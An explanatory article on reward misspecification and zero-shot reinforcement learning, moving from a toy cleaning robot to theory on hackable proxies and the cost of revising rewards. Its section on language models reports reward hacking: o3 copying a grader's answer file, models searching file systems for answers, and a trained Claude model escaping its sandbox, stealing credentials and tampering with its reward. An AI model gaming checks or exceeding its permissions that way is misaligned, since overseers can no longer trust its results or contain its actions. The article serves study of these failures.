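# Reward Misspecification, Reward-Free Environment Models and Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning

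## Rewards, proxies and tasks named only after training

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the rule that determines this number is usually the agent's only description of the task. Designers often write the rule imperfectly. An ordinary agent learns all its behaviour from one reward, so a mistake in the rule leads to mistakes in behaviour, and correcting them usually means training the agent again. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent first learns how its environment behaves from data with no task reward attached, and a person supplies the reward only when there is a task to do. This may make the reward easier to change, but it doesn't ensure that the reward is the right one.

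### States, actions and returns

Consider a cleaning robot at a junction between two rooms, L and R. It chooses a room, goes in and stays there for good.

The robot's *state*, written $s$, is its situation at a given moment. The three states here are the junction, room L and room R. Its *actions*, written $a$, are "left" and "right" at the junction and "stay" once it is in a room. The *transition function* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$. In this house each action has only one possible outcome, so $P(\text{L} \mid \text{junction}, \text{left}) = 1$. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent picks action $a$ in state $s$. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes how the agent and environment interact. At each step the agent uses its policy to pick an action, the environment returns a new state and a reward, and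 the cycle repeats, possibly until the agent reaches a terminal state.

Rewards keep arriving, so the agent needs a way to add them up. The *return* from step $t$ is

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks a reward by $\gamma^k$ when it comes $k$ steps later. With $\gamma = 0$, as Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, only the immediate reward counts, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the agent becomes more far-sighted. The cleaning robot has $\gamma = 0.9$. A constant reward $r$ at every step then adds up to $r/(1 - 0.9)$, or ten times $r$, which makes the sums below easy to do in one's head.

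The last piece is the *Q-function*, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, define it as

$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(s_1) + \gamma\, r(s_2) + \gamma^2 r(s_3) + \dots \;\Big|\; s, a\right]$$

where $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$ are the states the agent arrives in, one after another, and the reward $r$ depends only on those states. The subscript $r$ matters for everything that follows, because a different reward gives a different Q-function in the same environment. An agent that knows the Q-function of the best policy can act well by taking the action with the highest value in each state. The robot has only one real decision to make, so two numbers are enough: the value of left and the value of right.

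### True reward and proxy reward

The *true reward* is the reward function that would express what the designer wants. Suppose it is 0.8 per step in room L, where the robot cleans steadily, and −1 per step in room R, where the robot knocks dust about and leaves the floor dirtier. The robot receives only a *proxy reward*, computed from a sensor that counts the dust it picks up, including dust it has spilled. The sensor is accurate in room L, but in room R the proxy reward is +1 per step because the robot repeatedly spills dust and collects it again.

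| | Per step in L | Per step in R | Value of left | Value of right | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.8 | −1 | 8 | −10 | Left |
| Proxy reward | 0.8 | +1 | 8 | +10 | Right |

A robot that maximises the proxy turns right, and the designer loses 18 units of true return compared with turning left.

In practice, nobody has the true reward in a form a machine can use, so designers use a proxy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes two usual sources of this proxy. People write a formula by hand to approximate a complicated goal, or an algorithm infers the reward from human feedback, which may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context.

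*Reward misspecification* is a difference between the proxy and the true reward that changes which behaviour counts as best. Many differences do not change this. If the faulty sensor gave a reward of 0.5 in room R instead of 1, it would still be wrong there by 1.5 per step, but turning right would be worth 5 and turning left 8, so the robot would turn left, as the designer wants. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* measures reward error as the proxy minus the true reward, $\Delta(s,a) = \hat{R}(s,a) - R^*(s,a)$, and averages its size over the states and actions that a given policy visits. By this measure, the original sensor has no error for a robot that always turns left and an error of 2 per step for one that always turns right, because only the second robot enters room R, where the sensor is wrong.

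*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. Misspecification is a relation between the two reward functions, so it can exist without any hacking. The sensor in the junction example is misspecified before anyone switches the robot on. A badly trained robot that has never tried the right-hand door, and so keeps turning left, has a misspecified reward but is not hacking it, though it could well start to with more training.

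How bad behaviour must be to count as reward hacking is a matter of convention. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines it as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy. If the base policy is to toss a coin at the junction, its expected true return is −1. The proxy-trained robot turns right and earns −10, so it is hacking. If the base policy is always to turn right, the same behaviour is not hacking. For a driving task, the paper sensibly uses typical human driving as the base policy.

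*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) avoids the threshold by defining a property of the rewards themselves. Two reward functions are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Left and right at the junction are such a pair. The paper's example is also a household robot, with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1 when cleaned. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen never reverses a ranking. A proxy that rewards only the attic does, because it scores the attic at 1 and the other two rooms together at 0, when the true values are 1 and 2. So a designer can sometimes leave things out of a reward safely, but it is hard to tell by eye when. The definition is deliberately strict and makes no assumption about which policies training will pass through. A hackable pair of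 rewards therefore shows that a proxy could mislead, but not whether it will mislead any particular agent.

A narrower term, *reward tampering*, refers to an agent corrupting the process that generates its reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor or with the memory that stores the signal. The cleaning robot feeds spilled dust to its sensor without interfering with the sensor itself, so its behavior looks like the other category, reward gaming, although Skalse and colleagues consider the line between the two somewhat imprecise.

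### Supplying the reward at test time

In Touati and colleagues' definition of zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent first computes a compact representation of its environment from *reward-free data*, which are records of the form (state, action, next state). Once a reward is specified, the agent must use that representation to produce a good policy immediately, "via only elementary computations without any further planning or learning", where planning means searching over predicted futures to choose actions. Ideally, the policy should perform about as well as a *supervised baseline*, an ordinary agent trained on the same data with the task's rewards filled in.

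They point out that the problem is easy if one ignores practicality. One could list every possible reward to some precision, train an optimal policy for each, and look up the right one when the task is named. This works for the junction, where only two policies exist. For a walking robot the list would be far too long, so a usable method has to exploit what the policies have in common. For example, an agent that has learned to get from one place to a second, and from there to a third, has already learned much about getting from the first to the third.

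From reward-free records, the cleaning robot learns that turning left puts it in room L at every later step, which amounts to ten discounted visits. This discounted count of future visits is called the *successor measure*. When the robot is given a reward, it multiplies each room's reward per visit by the discounted visits to that room. With the proxy, it computes 8 for left and 10 for right, so it turns right. If the true reward replaces the proxy, the same stored knowledge gives 8 and −10, and the robot turns left without retraining. The correction takes almost no extra computation, but someone first has to notice that the sensor was counting spilled dust, and they could not learn that from the robot's knowledge of the two rooms.

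A person can specify the reward as an explicit function of the state, such as 1 at a known goal and 0 everywhere else, or provide sample states labelled with their rewards, from which the agent infers the rewards of other states. Touati and colleagues call the method "truly zero-shot" when it has the function and "few-shot, zero-planning" when it has only samples. Most of the field does not follow this distinction. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026), for instance, defines zero-shot learning in terms of labelled samples and requires that the agent not update what it learned in pretraining.

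In their main experiments, Touati and colleagues specified each task with 10,000 reward samples, except in a maze, where they gave the agent the goal itself. Whether 10,000 is "few" depends on how the labels are produced. A simulator can easily compute them from a formula, but they would be a great deal of work for a person judging states one at a time. A person would have to do that work if the aim is to avoid relying on a faulty formula.

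Either way, the policy needs the reward as an input, and a neural network cannot accept an arbitrary function. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains that most methods therefore encode the reward as a short list of numbers $z$, the *task vector*, and train one policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ that behaves differently for different values of $z$. Three numbers completely describe any reward in the junction example. With a continuous range of states, however, a reward function holds more information than any fixed-length list can. The encoding is then necessarily an approximation, so an agent given the true reward may still act on a slightly different one.

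"Reward-free" means that the data contains no rewards, but training may still use them. During pretraining, many methods draw task vectors at random, treat each one as a task, and train on the rewards it implies. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) call this *pseudo reward-free* learning in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, because the invented rewards carry no information about the later tasks.

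### Other meanings of "zero-shot"

Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, "zero-shot" describes a different problem, in which the environment changes. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) covers policies that face unfamiliar versions of their training environment with no extra training and no data from the new versions. In a standard test on Procgen, a suite of games with automatically generated levels, the agent trains on 200 levels and then plays levels drawn from the full range. Moving a policy from a simulator to a physical robot is an instance of the same problem if the robot gets no practice in the real world.

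*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2025) uses the term "zero-shot reinforcement learning" for both new tasks and new physics. A thermostat agent trained to hold a house at 22°C faces a new task if it is then asked for 18°C, and new physics if it is moved to an office block and still asked for 22°C. Touati and colleagues' definition covers only the change of temperature. It assumes a fixed transition function, so an agent that meets the definition may still fail in the office.

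An older use of "zero-shot" refers to following new instructions. In *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Singh and colleagues (2017) trained agents on subtasks, then tested them on unseen instructions and longer sequences of instructions. The new tasks still belonged to a family that the designers had chosen in advance, whereas Touati and colleagues want no predefined family.

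They also leave out *goal-conditioned* agents, which learn to reach any state on request, for the same reason. Such an agent has a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and it cannot handle a reward that varies from state to state along the way. Given the command "fetch this object while avoiding that area", it could fetch the object but could not take the instruction to avoid the area. Di Ventura and colleagues instead treat goal-reaching as a special case of zero-shot learning, in which the set of permitted rewards is small and the goal state itself serves as the task vector. Under either definition, a goal-conditioned agent is clearly less useful for dealing with reward misspecification, because many corrections a designer would want to make, such as a penalty for spilling, are not goals to reach.

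Many agents pretrain without a task reward and are then fine-tuned once the reward is known, often learning much faster than they would from scratch. Zero-shot methods also pretrain without a task reward, but fine-tuning falls outside the definition because it updates the agent's parameters after the reward is known. One-step models, which predict the next state and search over those predictions when a reward arrives, need no new training but do need planning, so they fall outside the definition too.

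### The limit on computation

All of these definitions allow some computation at test time, but none sets a numerical limit. Touati and colleagues accept averaging over the samples and fitting a linear regression as elementary. Di Ventura and colleagues rule out parameter optimisation, planning and "substantial computation", but set no threshold for "substantial" because any number would be arbitrary. They describe zero-shot as a spectrum. For example, one family of methods keeps a library of policies and compares their values under the new reward, which is quick with ten policies and slow with a million.

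The proposed criterion, *instant extraction*, classifies methods by the kind of work left after pretraining rather than the amount. A method satisfies it if pretraining has already produced a policy that depends on the reward, so that a new reward yields behaviour without a further search for a policy. The forward-backward representation, two learned functions that together approximate the successor measure, satisfies the criterion because it computes a task vector from a single average and already has a policy for that vector. The Proto Successor Measure also learns about the environment without a reward, but its basic form does not satisfy the criterion because it has to solve a constrained optimisation problem for each new task.

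A method called zero-shot in a paper's title may not pass the test of instant extraction. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) runs a fixed number of rounds of iterative search over task vectors for every task, and compares its scores with those of the forward-backward representation on the same benchmark. The search does not change the pretrained knowledge, and it may well be worth the time it takes. But it begins after the reward is known, so the two methods differ by that test, and a higher score for the search method partly reflects the extra computation.

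## How trained agents inherit the errors of a proxy reward

The argument for keeping the reward out of training assumes that agents trained on a faulty reward inherit its errors. The robot at the junction does inherit them, but that example was designed to produce this result.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer could optimise a proxy without risk. They call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. An *equivalent* proxy, which ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, is unhackable. So is a *trivial* proxy, which gives every policy the same value, but it is useless for training. A designer would like a proxy between these two that is simpler than the true reward and omits some of its details, but is still unhackable.

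For most sets of policies, no such reward exists. The main theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Suppose the policies under consideration include an *open set*, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment to its action probabilities. Then any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable with respect to each other are equivalent. The set of all policies meets this condition in every such environment.

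The proof depends on the fact that a policy's value is linear in its visit counts:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. If a change of policy shifts these counts by $d$, it changes the value by $\sum R(s,a)\,d(s,a)$. Inside an open set, the agent can make a small shift in any direction the environment allows. Some shift raises the value under the first reward and lowers it under the second, unless the two rewards are positive multiples of each other along those directions or one of them is constant.

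In the three-room house, the proxy that ignores only the kitchen is safe if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It stops being safe if the robot can choose at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, nine days out of ten, averages 0.9 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The first robot therefore scores higher on the proxy even though it does worse on the true reward.

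It doesn't help to consider only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets still contain open sets. For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is non-trivial and not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in that theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, as at the junction, the visit counts always lie on one line, and a proxy can only rank them as the true reward does, reverse that ranking or rank them equally. The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but the one a designer has already written may still be unsafe.

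The definition is so strict that a hackable proxy may be harmless in practice. For example, a dishwashing agent is unlikely to solve climate change while learning its job, so it matters little if the proxy doesn't reward that. Skalse and colleagues still recommend using learned rewards as aids to training a policy, which people should then validate, and not as specifications that are safe to maximise. Inverse reward design is based on a similar doubt, and treats a written reward as evidence about the true one.

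Errors in an agent's model of the environment can cause the same problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward fixed and compares two transition functions, calling them *exploitable* if some pair of policies ranks in opposite orders under the two. Exploitability is again essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and for finite sets the paper found no counterpart to the reassuring theorem. An agent with a perfect reward can therefore still prefer the wrong policy because its model of the environment is slightly wrong. The paper also derives a horizon within which planning is safe if small reversals are tolerated.

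### Nine faulty rewards in simulation

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic attempt to measure how often training finds the reversals. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated environments, trained agents on each proxy and scored them on a separate true reward. The agents controlled self-driving cars in traffic, set social-distancing rules in an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

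The proxies had three types of fault. A *misweighted* proxy gives the right considerations the wrong relative weights. A proxy with an *ontological* fault uses a different measure of the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with a *scope* fault measures the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

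| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Type | Did true reward fall in larger agents? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
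| Epidemic | Health cost too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The main experiment varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the environment. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*.

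In the traffic example, the agent controls cars joining a highway, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. Small networks learned to merge, which slows the highway traffic a little. Larger networks, past the drop, learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the highway far outnumber those waiting to join, but it made the average commute much longer because the cars on the ramp stayed there. Extending the trend from the smaller networks, which merged acceptably, would not have predicted this change.

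Network size was one of several measures of capability. Giving the traffic agent finer control over its acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing in the epidemic, which gave the agent better information about infections, had a similar but smaller effect. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement raised both rewards at first, then lowered the true one. The table counts a proxy with that fault as harmless, which seems to hold for larger networks but not for longer training.

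Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each agent and found it positive in most cases, including some where hacking occurred. The correlation was higher for agents at the start of training than for trained ones, so a designer who tested a proxy on an early agent would have found it fairly trustworthy. Monitoring for this drop in correlation was also hard. Pan and colleagues built detectors that compared each agent with a trusted one, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

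The researchers picked the faults, so the five-out-of-nine figure can't be used to estimate how often real rewards fail. They also picked the true rewards, and the diabetes result depends heavily on that choice. The agent reduced the patient's medical risk, which the proxy rewarded, and this counts as a failure only because the researchers defined the true reward as the patient's expected costs. Many patients would have considered the proxy the true reward. The traffic cases are more convincing because hardly anyone wants cars to stop on the ramp permanently.

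### Language models trained on checkable tasks

Much of the current evidence comes from large language models. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check, often software tasks where the reward depends on passing a set of tests. The tests are a proxy for working software, and a model can pass them without producing software that works.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measures the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing models from before and after this training, using four pairs of openly available models and eight tasks. In one task, the model must summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the model can see that the checker tests only the format of the answers. A model that invents the missing summary is gaming the task. In all four pairs,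 the later model gamed the tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Averaged over models, the rate rose by 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others, which is consistent with these models' heavy training on code and mathematics. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning, so it may already have learned some gaming from them.

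Part of the increase may reflect greater competence, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat at them. A comparison of two DeepSeek models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) has a related difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The models share an architecture and initial training, but all their later training differs, so Thaman rightly treats the gap as an association rather than a causal effect.

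In one task that Thaman logged, the agent has to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte server log, which takes about eight steps to do properly. A run of OpenAI's o3 exploited the test by listing the folder, finding the grader's answer file and copying the answers in two steps. When Thaman removed access to that file, the same model did the task properly. Across the benchmark, such repairs cut exploits by 87.7% without reducing the success rate, but they change only the test, not the model.

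How often a model hacks its reward varies widely with the task. The evaluation organisation METR, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), found that o3 hacked 0.7% of runs on one collection of software tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could read the entire scoring function. It hacked every run of one task. *SpecBench* (2026) reports higher scores without real improvement in 73.8% of evaluations on a set of tasks that involved speeding up code. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted loopholes in 21 games, found that a model's rate of hacking in one setting did not predict its rate in another, so a single overall rate for a model means very little.

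METR also points out that its tests give the models no reward, so the hacking it saw was a habit from training that persisted without one. The models could often identify the hacking as unwanted. After o3 planned to copy a precomputed answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

It is less clear what this habit leads to. For *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production training environments, chosen because they were known to be hackable. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward function. The checkpoint they started from never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model behaved well when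 there was no obvious grader to satisfy, so ordinary tests would have had trouble detecting the problem. The researchers present the result as an example of what training might produce if a developer made little effort to prevent hacking.

Some results are milder. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to hack software tests became more deceptive about its use of tools during training, but scored 0% on the paper's main test for broader misbehaviour. Anthropic investigated four real incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during security evaluations. It found no single cause for the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and this tendency did not increase during reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a plausible contributor to recent incidents of this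 kind, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a general tendency to follow the grader, rather than only specific tricks. They took checkpoints from an o3 training run and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents said that graders rewarded a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the developer, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour measures how far a model follows the grader over the other authority. This difference tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while sensitivity to the other authorities changed much less. A model like this would probably adapt to a corrected grader, including any faults it still had.

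Zero-shot agents are tested differently. Researchers mostly ask them to make simulated bodies walk, run or reach a point. The simulator computes the reward from quantities such as position and speed, using code the agent can't access. More importantly, researchers treat that formula as the true reward, so a high score is a success by definition and no result can reveal reward hacking. Pan and colleagues' simulations match the problem more closely because they score each agent on a second reward that it never trained on. The source of the error also differs. A zero-shot agent pretrains without a task reward, so it can't pick up a habit like o3's from one, but it will pursue a faulty reward as soon as someone supplies it.

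### When the errors grow

Many proxies work well enough. Skalse and colleagues observed in 2022 that developers had usually avoided reward hacking with some care. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies did no harm as networks grew, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an exploit rate of 0% on Thaman's standard tasks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce reward hacking on purpose, using reinforcement learning on coding models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for loopholes.

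*Correlated Proxies* accepts that proxies for complex tasks are nearly always wrong somewhere. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that its comparison with a base policy is a looser standard than Skalse and colleagues' and applies only to proxies that already correlate with the true reward. It is more useful to an engineer. But it applies to the policy that scores highest on the proxy, and a partly trained agent may be far from that policy, so a proxy can look fine for a long time before it fails.

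Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the agent already tries now and then, so it can't reinforce a loophole that the model never tries. EleutherAI's result is consistent with this. A more capable model is more likely to find the loophole, which would explain why Pan and colleagues' larger networks did worse on the true reward. More computation alone has a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every model they tested gamed tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but in half the cases the difference was within the margin of error, and every model gamed at least one task less when it reasoned more.

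Task difficulty may matter more. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models unseen programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model searched for the answers anyway, first in the project's history and then in the rest of the file system, and the attempts clustered on the hardest problems. Thaman also found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks had more on harder versions. A proxy that works on easy tasks may therefore stop working when the honest solution becomes harder, even if the reward stays the same.

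When the proxy and the true reward favour the same skills, more optimisation can raise both. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, although the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and gained points by passing checkpoints, so the faulty proxy did no harm on the whole. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, and so collected a high proxy reward.

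## The cost of revising a reward, and the case for learning the environment first

Pan and colleagues could score their traffic agents on a true reward, but a designer normally has only a proxy. The designer usually checks it by training an agent and watching what it does. If the agent behaves badly, the designer edits the reward and trains again.

### Trial and error

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely, mostly by corresponding with the researchers. Eight research groups explained how they chose their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum of considerations, then changed the weights or the considerations by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably.

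Eight groups in one field is a small sample, but designing rewards by trial and error seems common elsewhere too. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

They then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them PhD students, design a reward for a small grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Its task is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

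Fifty-three percent of participants submitted a reward that was wrong for at least some layouts of the grid, so even an agent that maximised it perfectly would do the task badly in those layouts. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

One participant gave 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The ranking is sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 at every step. Most participants (83%) chose values by ranking the conditions this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

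Trial and error also ties a reward to the agent the designer tested it on. Booth and colleagues trained simple agents on 5,196 different rewards for the grid world and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger during training. When they lowered only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked the rewards again, the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With one reward, agents went about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 12,600 at 0.99. In a smaller test with 107 rewards and four algorithms, most pairs of algorithms also produced unrelated rankings.

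These scores cover the whole of training, so a low score may reflect slow learning rather than a wrong goal. Even so, a designer who switches to a better algorithm may have to tune the reward again.

### The price of a revision

The time needed to revise a reward depends mainly on how long it takes to train one agent. In the grid world, a neural-network agent takes 3 to 11 minutes. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 40 to 50 minutes for each reward tried on a language model, and about 40 hours for a search over 50 rewards on one graphics processor. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports 12 to 72 hours per training run for biomechanical simulations of a human arm doing tasks such as typing. At that rate, trying four rewards one after another would take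 two to twelve days.

Language models can now write and revise rewards, which saves the designer time, but each new reward still requires training a policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several such systems on simulated robots. In a typical search, the language model writes eight rewards, the system trains a policy on each, and the language model uses the results to write the next eight. After five rounds, the system has trained 40 policies.

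| Benchmark | What the agent controls | Searches | Total computing time | Average per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World MT10 | Robot arm moving objects | 800 | 4,200 hours on 8 virtual CPUs | 5.3 hours |
| Gym MuJoCo | Simple simulated bodies | 400 | 1,400 hours on 8 virtual CPUs | 3.5 hours |
| Assistax | Robot arm helping a patient | 214 | 1,600 GPU-hours | 7.5 GPU-hours |
| HumanoidBench | Humanoid walking or crawling | 93 | 2,200 GPU-hours | 24 GPU-hours |

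One of the systems trains only four policies per search, which lowers the averages in the first two rows. Training each policy on HumanoidBench took a little over half an hour on one high-end processor. That is practical for a laboratory but slow for someone who wants to try an idea and see the result. On a physical robot, the designer must also consider wear and accidents, and Jeen considers unconstrained trial and error in the real world infeasible.

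Some of the systems avoid retraining from scratch after a correction by starting each round from the best policy found so far, a technique called a *warm start*. The benchmark study tested 30 such design choices and found a clear benefit from only four, which did not include warm starts. However, it measured final scores and did not study ways to save computation.

Learning a reward from examples of good behaviour also involves repeated training. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual procedure, called inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm finds the best policy for its current estimate of the reward, compares that policy with the examples, adjusts the estimate and repeats.

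It is also unclear how much later revisions improve the reward itself. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measures how far each round's best reward is from the benchmark's own reward, using a distance that is 0 when two rewards favour the same policies. On the robot-arm tasks, the language models' first rewards were already fairly close, at about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of system and task and rose significantly in 10. The searches found policies that scored better, but the rewards generally did not get closer to the benchmark's.

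The benchmark's reward is itself a proxy. Of 67 learned humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies that hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well. The raters were only two researchers on the project, but another failure doesn't depend on their judgment. A robot arm scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

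### The argument for learning the environment first

The case for postponing the reward combines these findings with a fact about environments:

1. The reward an agent receives is a proxy for what the designer wants.
2. An agent trained to maximise a proxy inherits its errors.
3. The designer discovers many of these errors only after training.
4. Each correction requires more training, which is expensive.
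5. The transition function, which determines where actions lead, doesn't depend on the reward.
6. The agent should therefore learn the transitions once, without a task reward, and receive rewards later.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the claim that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent has to optimise a proxy. Skalse, Pan and their colleagues studied what happens when an agent does this. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, observed that designers revise rewards by trial and error, and proposed exploring the environment once so that designers could specify any reward afterwards. Di Ventura and colleagues describe the mathematical separation of transitions from rewards that makes this possible.

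Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) come close to making the full case for learning the environment first in *RLZero*. They say that even experts can't specify rewards with confidence, because agents so often hack them, and that training a new policy for each instruction takes a lot of resources. Their system starts with an agent pretrained on reward-free data. But the user gives it an instruction in ordinary language instead of a reward, and the system tries to imitate a generated video of the task.

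Rewards are proxies in most practical tasks, but some of the errors are avoidable. In the grid world, the true measure of success was simple enough to serve as the reward, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Almost every participant (97%) still added rewards for intermediate steps such as drinking. Designers use this practice, called *reward shaping*, because agents often learn slowly from a reward that arrives only on success. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers used shaping, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane. An agent that has already learned how its environment works needs such hints less, so a designer could give it a reward closer to the real goal. This seems to be a good reason to specify the reward later, in addition to avoiding retraining.

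**Agents inherit the errors.** They often do, although some of Pan and colleagues' faulty proxies did no harm.

Many of the reward errors that appear after training can be found beforehand with simple calculations. Knox and colleagues imagined two car journeys, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway and one in which it never leaves its parking space. They calculated the return of both under nine published rewards, and the crash had the higher return under seven. They then worked out how often a car could crash before each reward gave a higher return for staying parked. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 and still get a higher return by driving.

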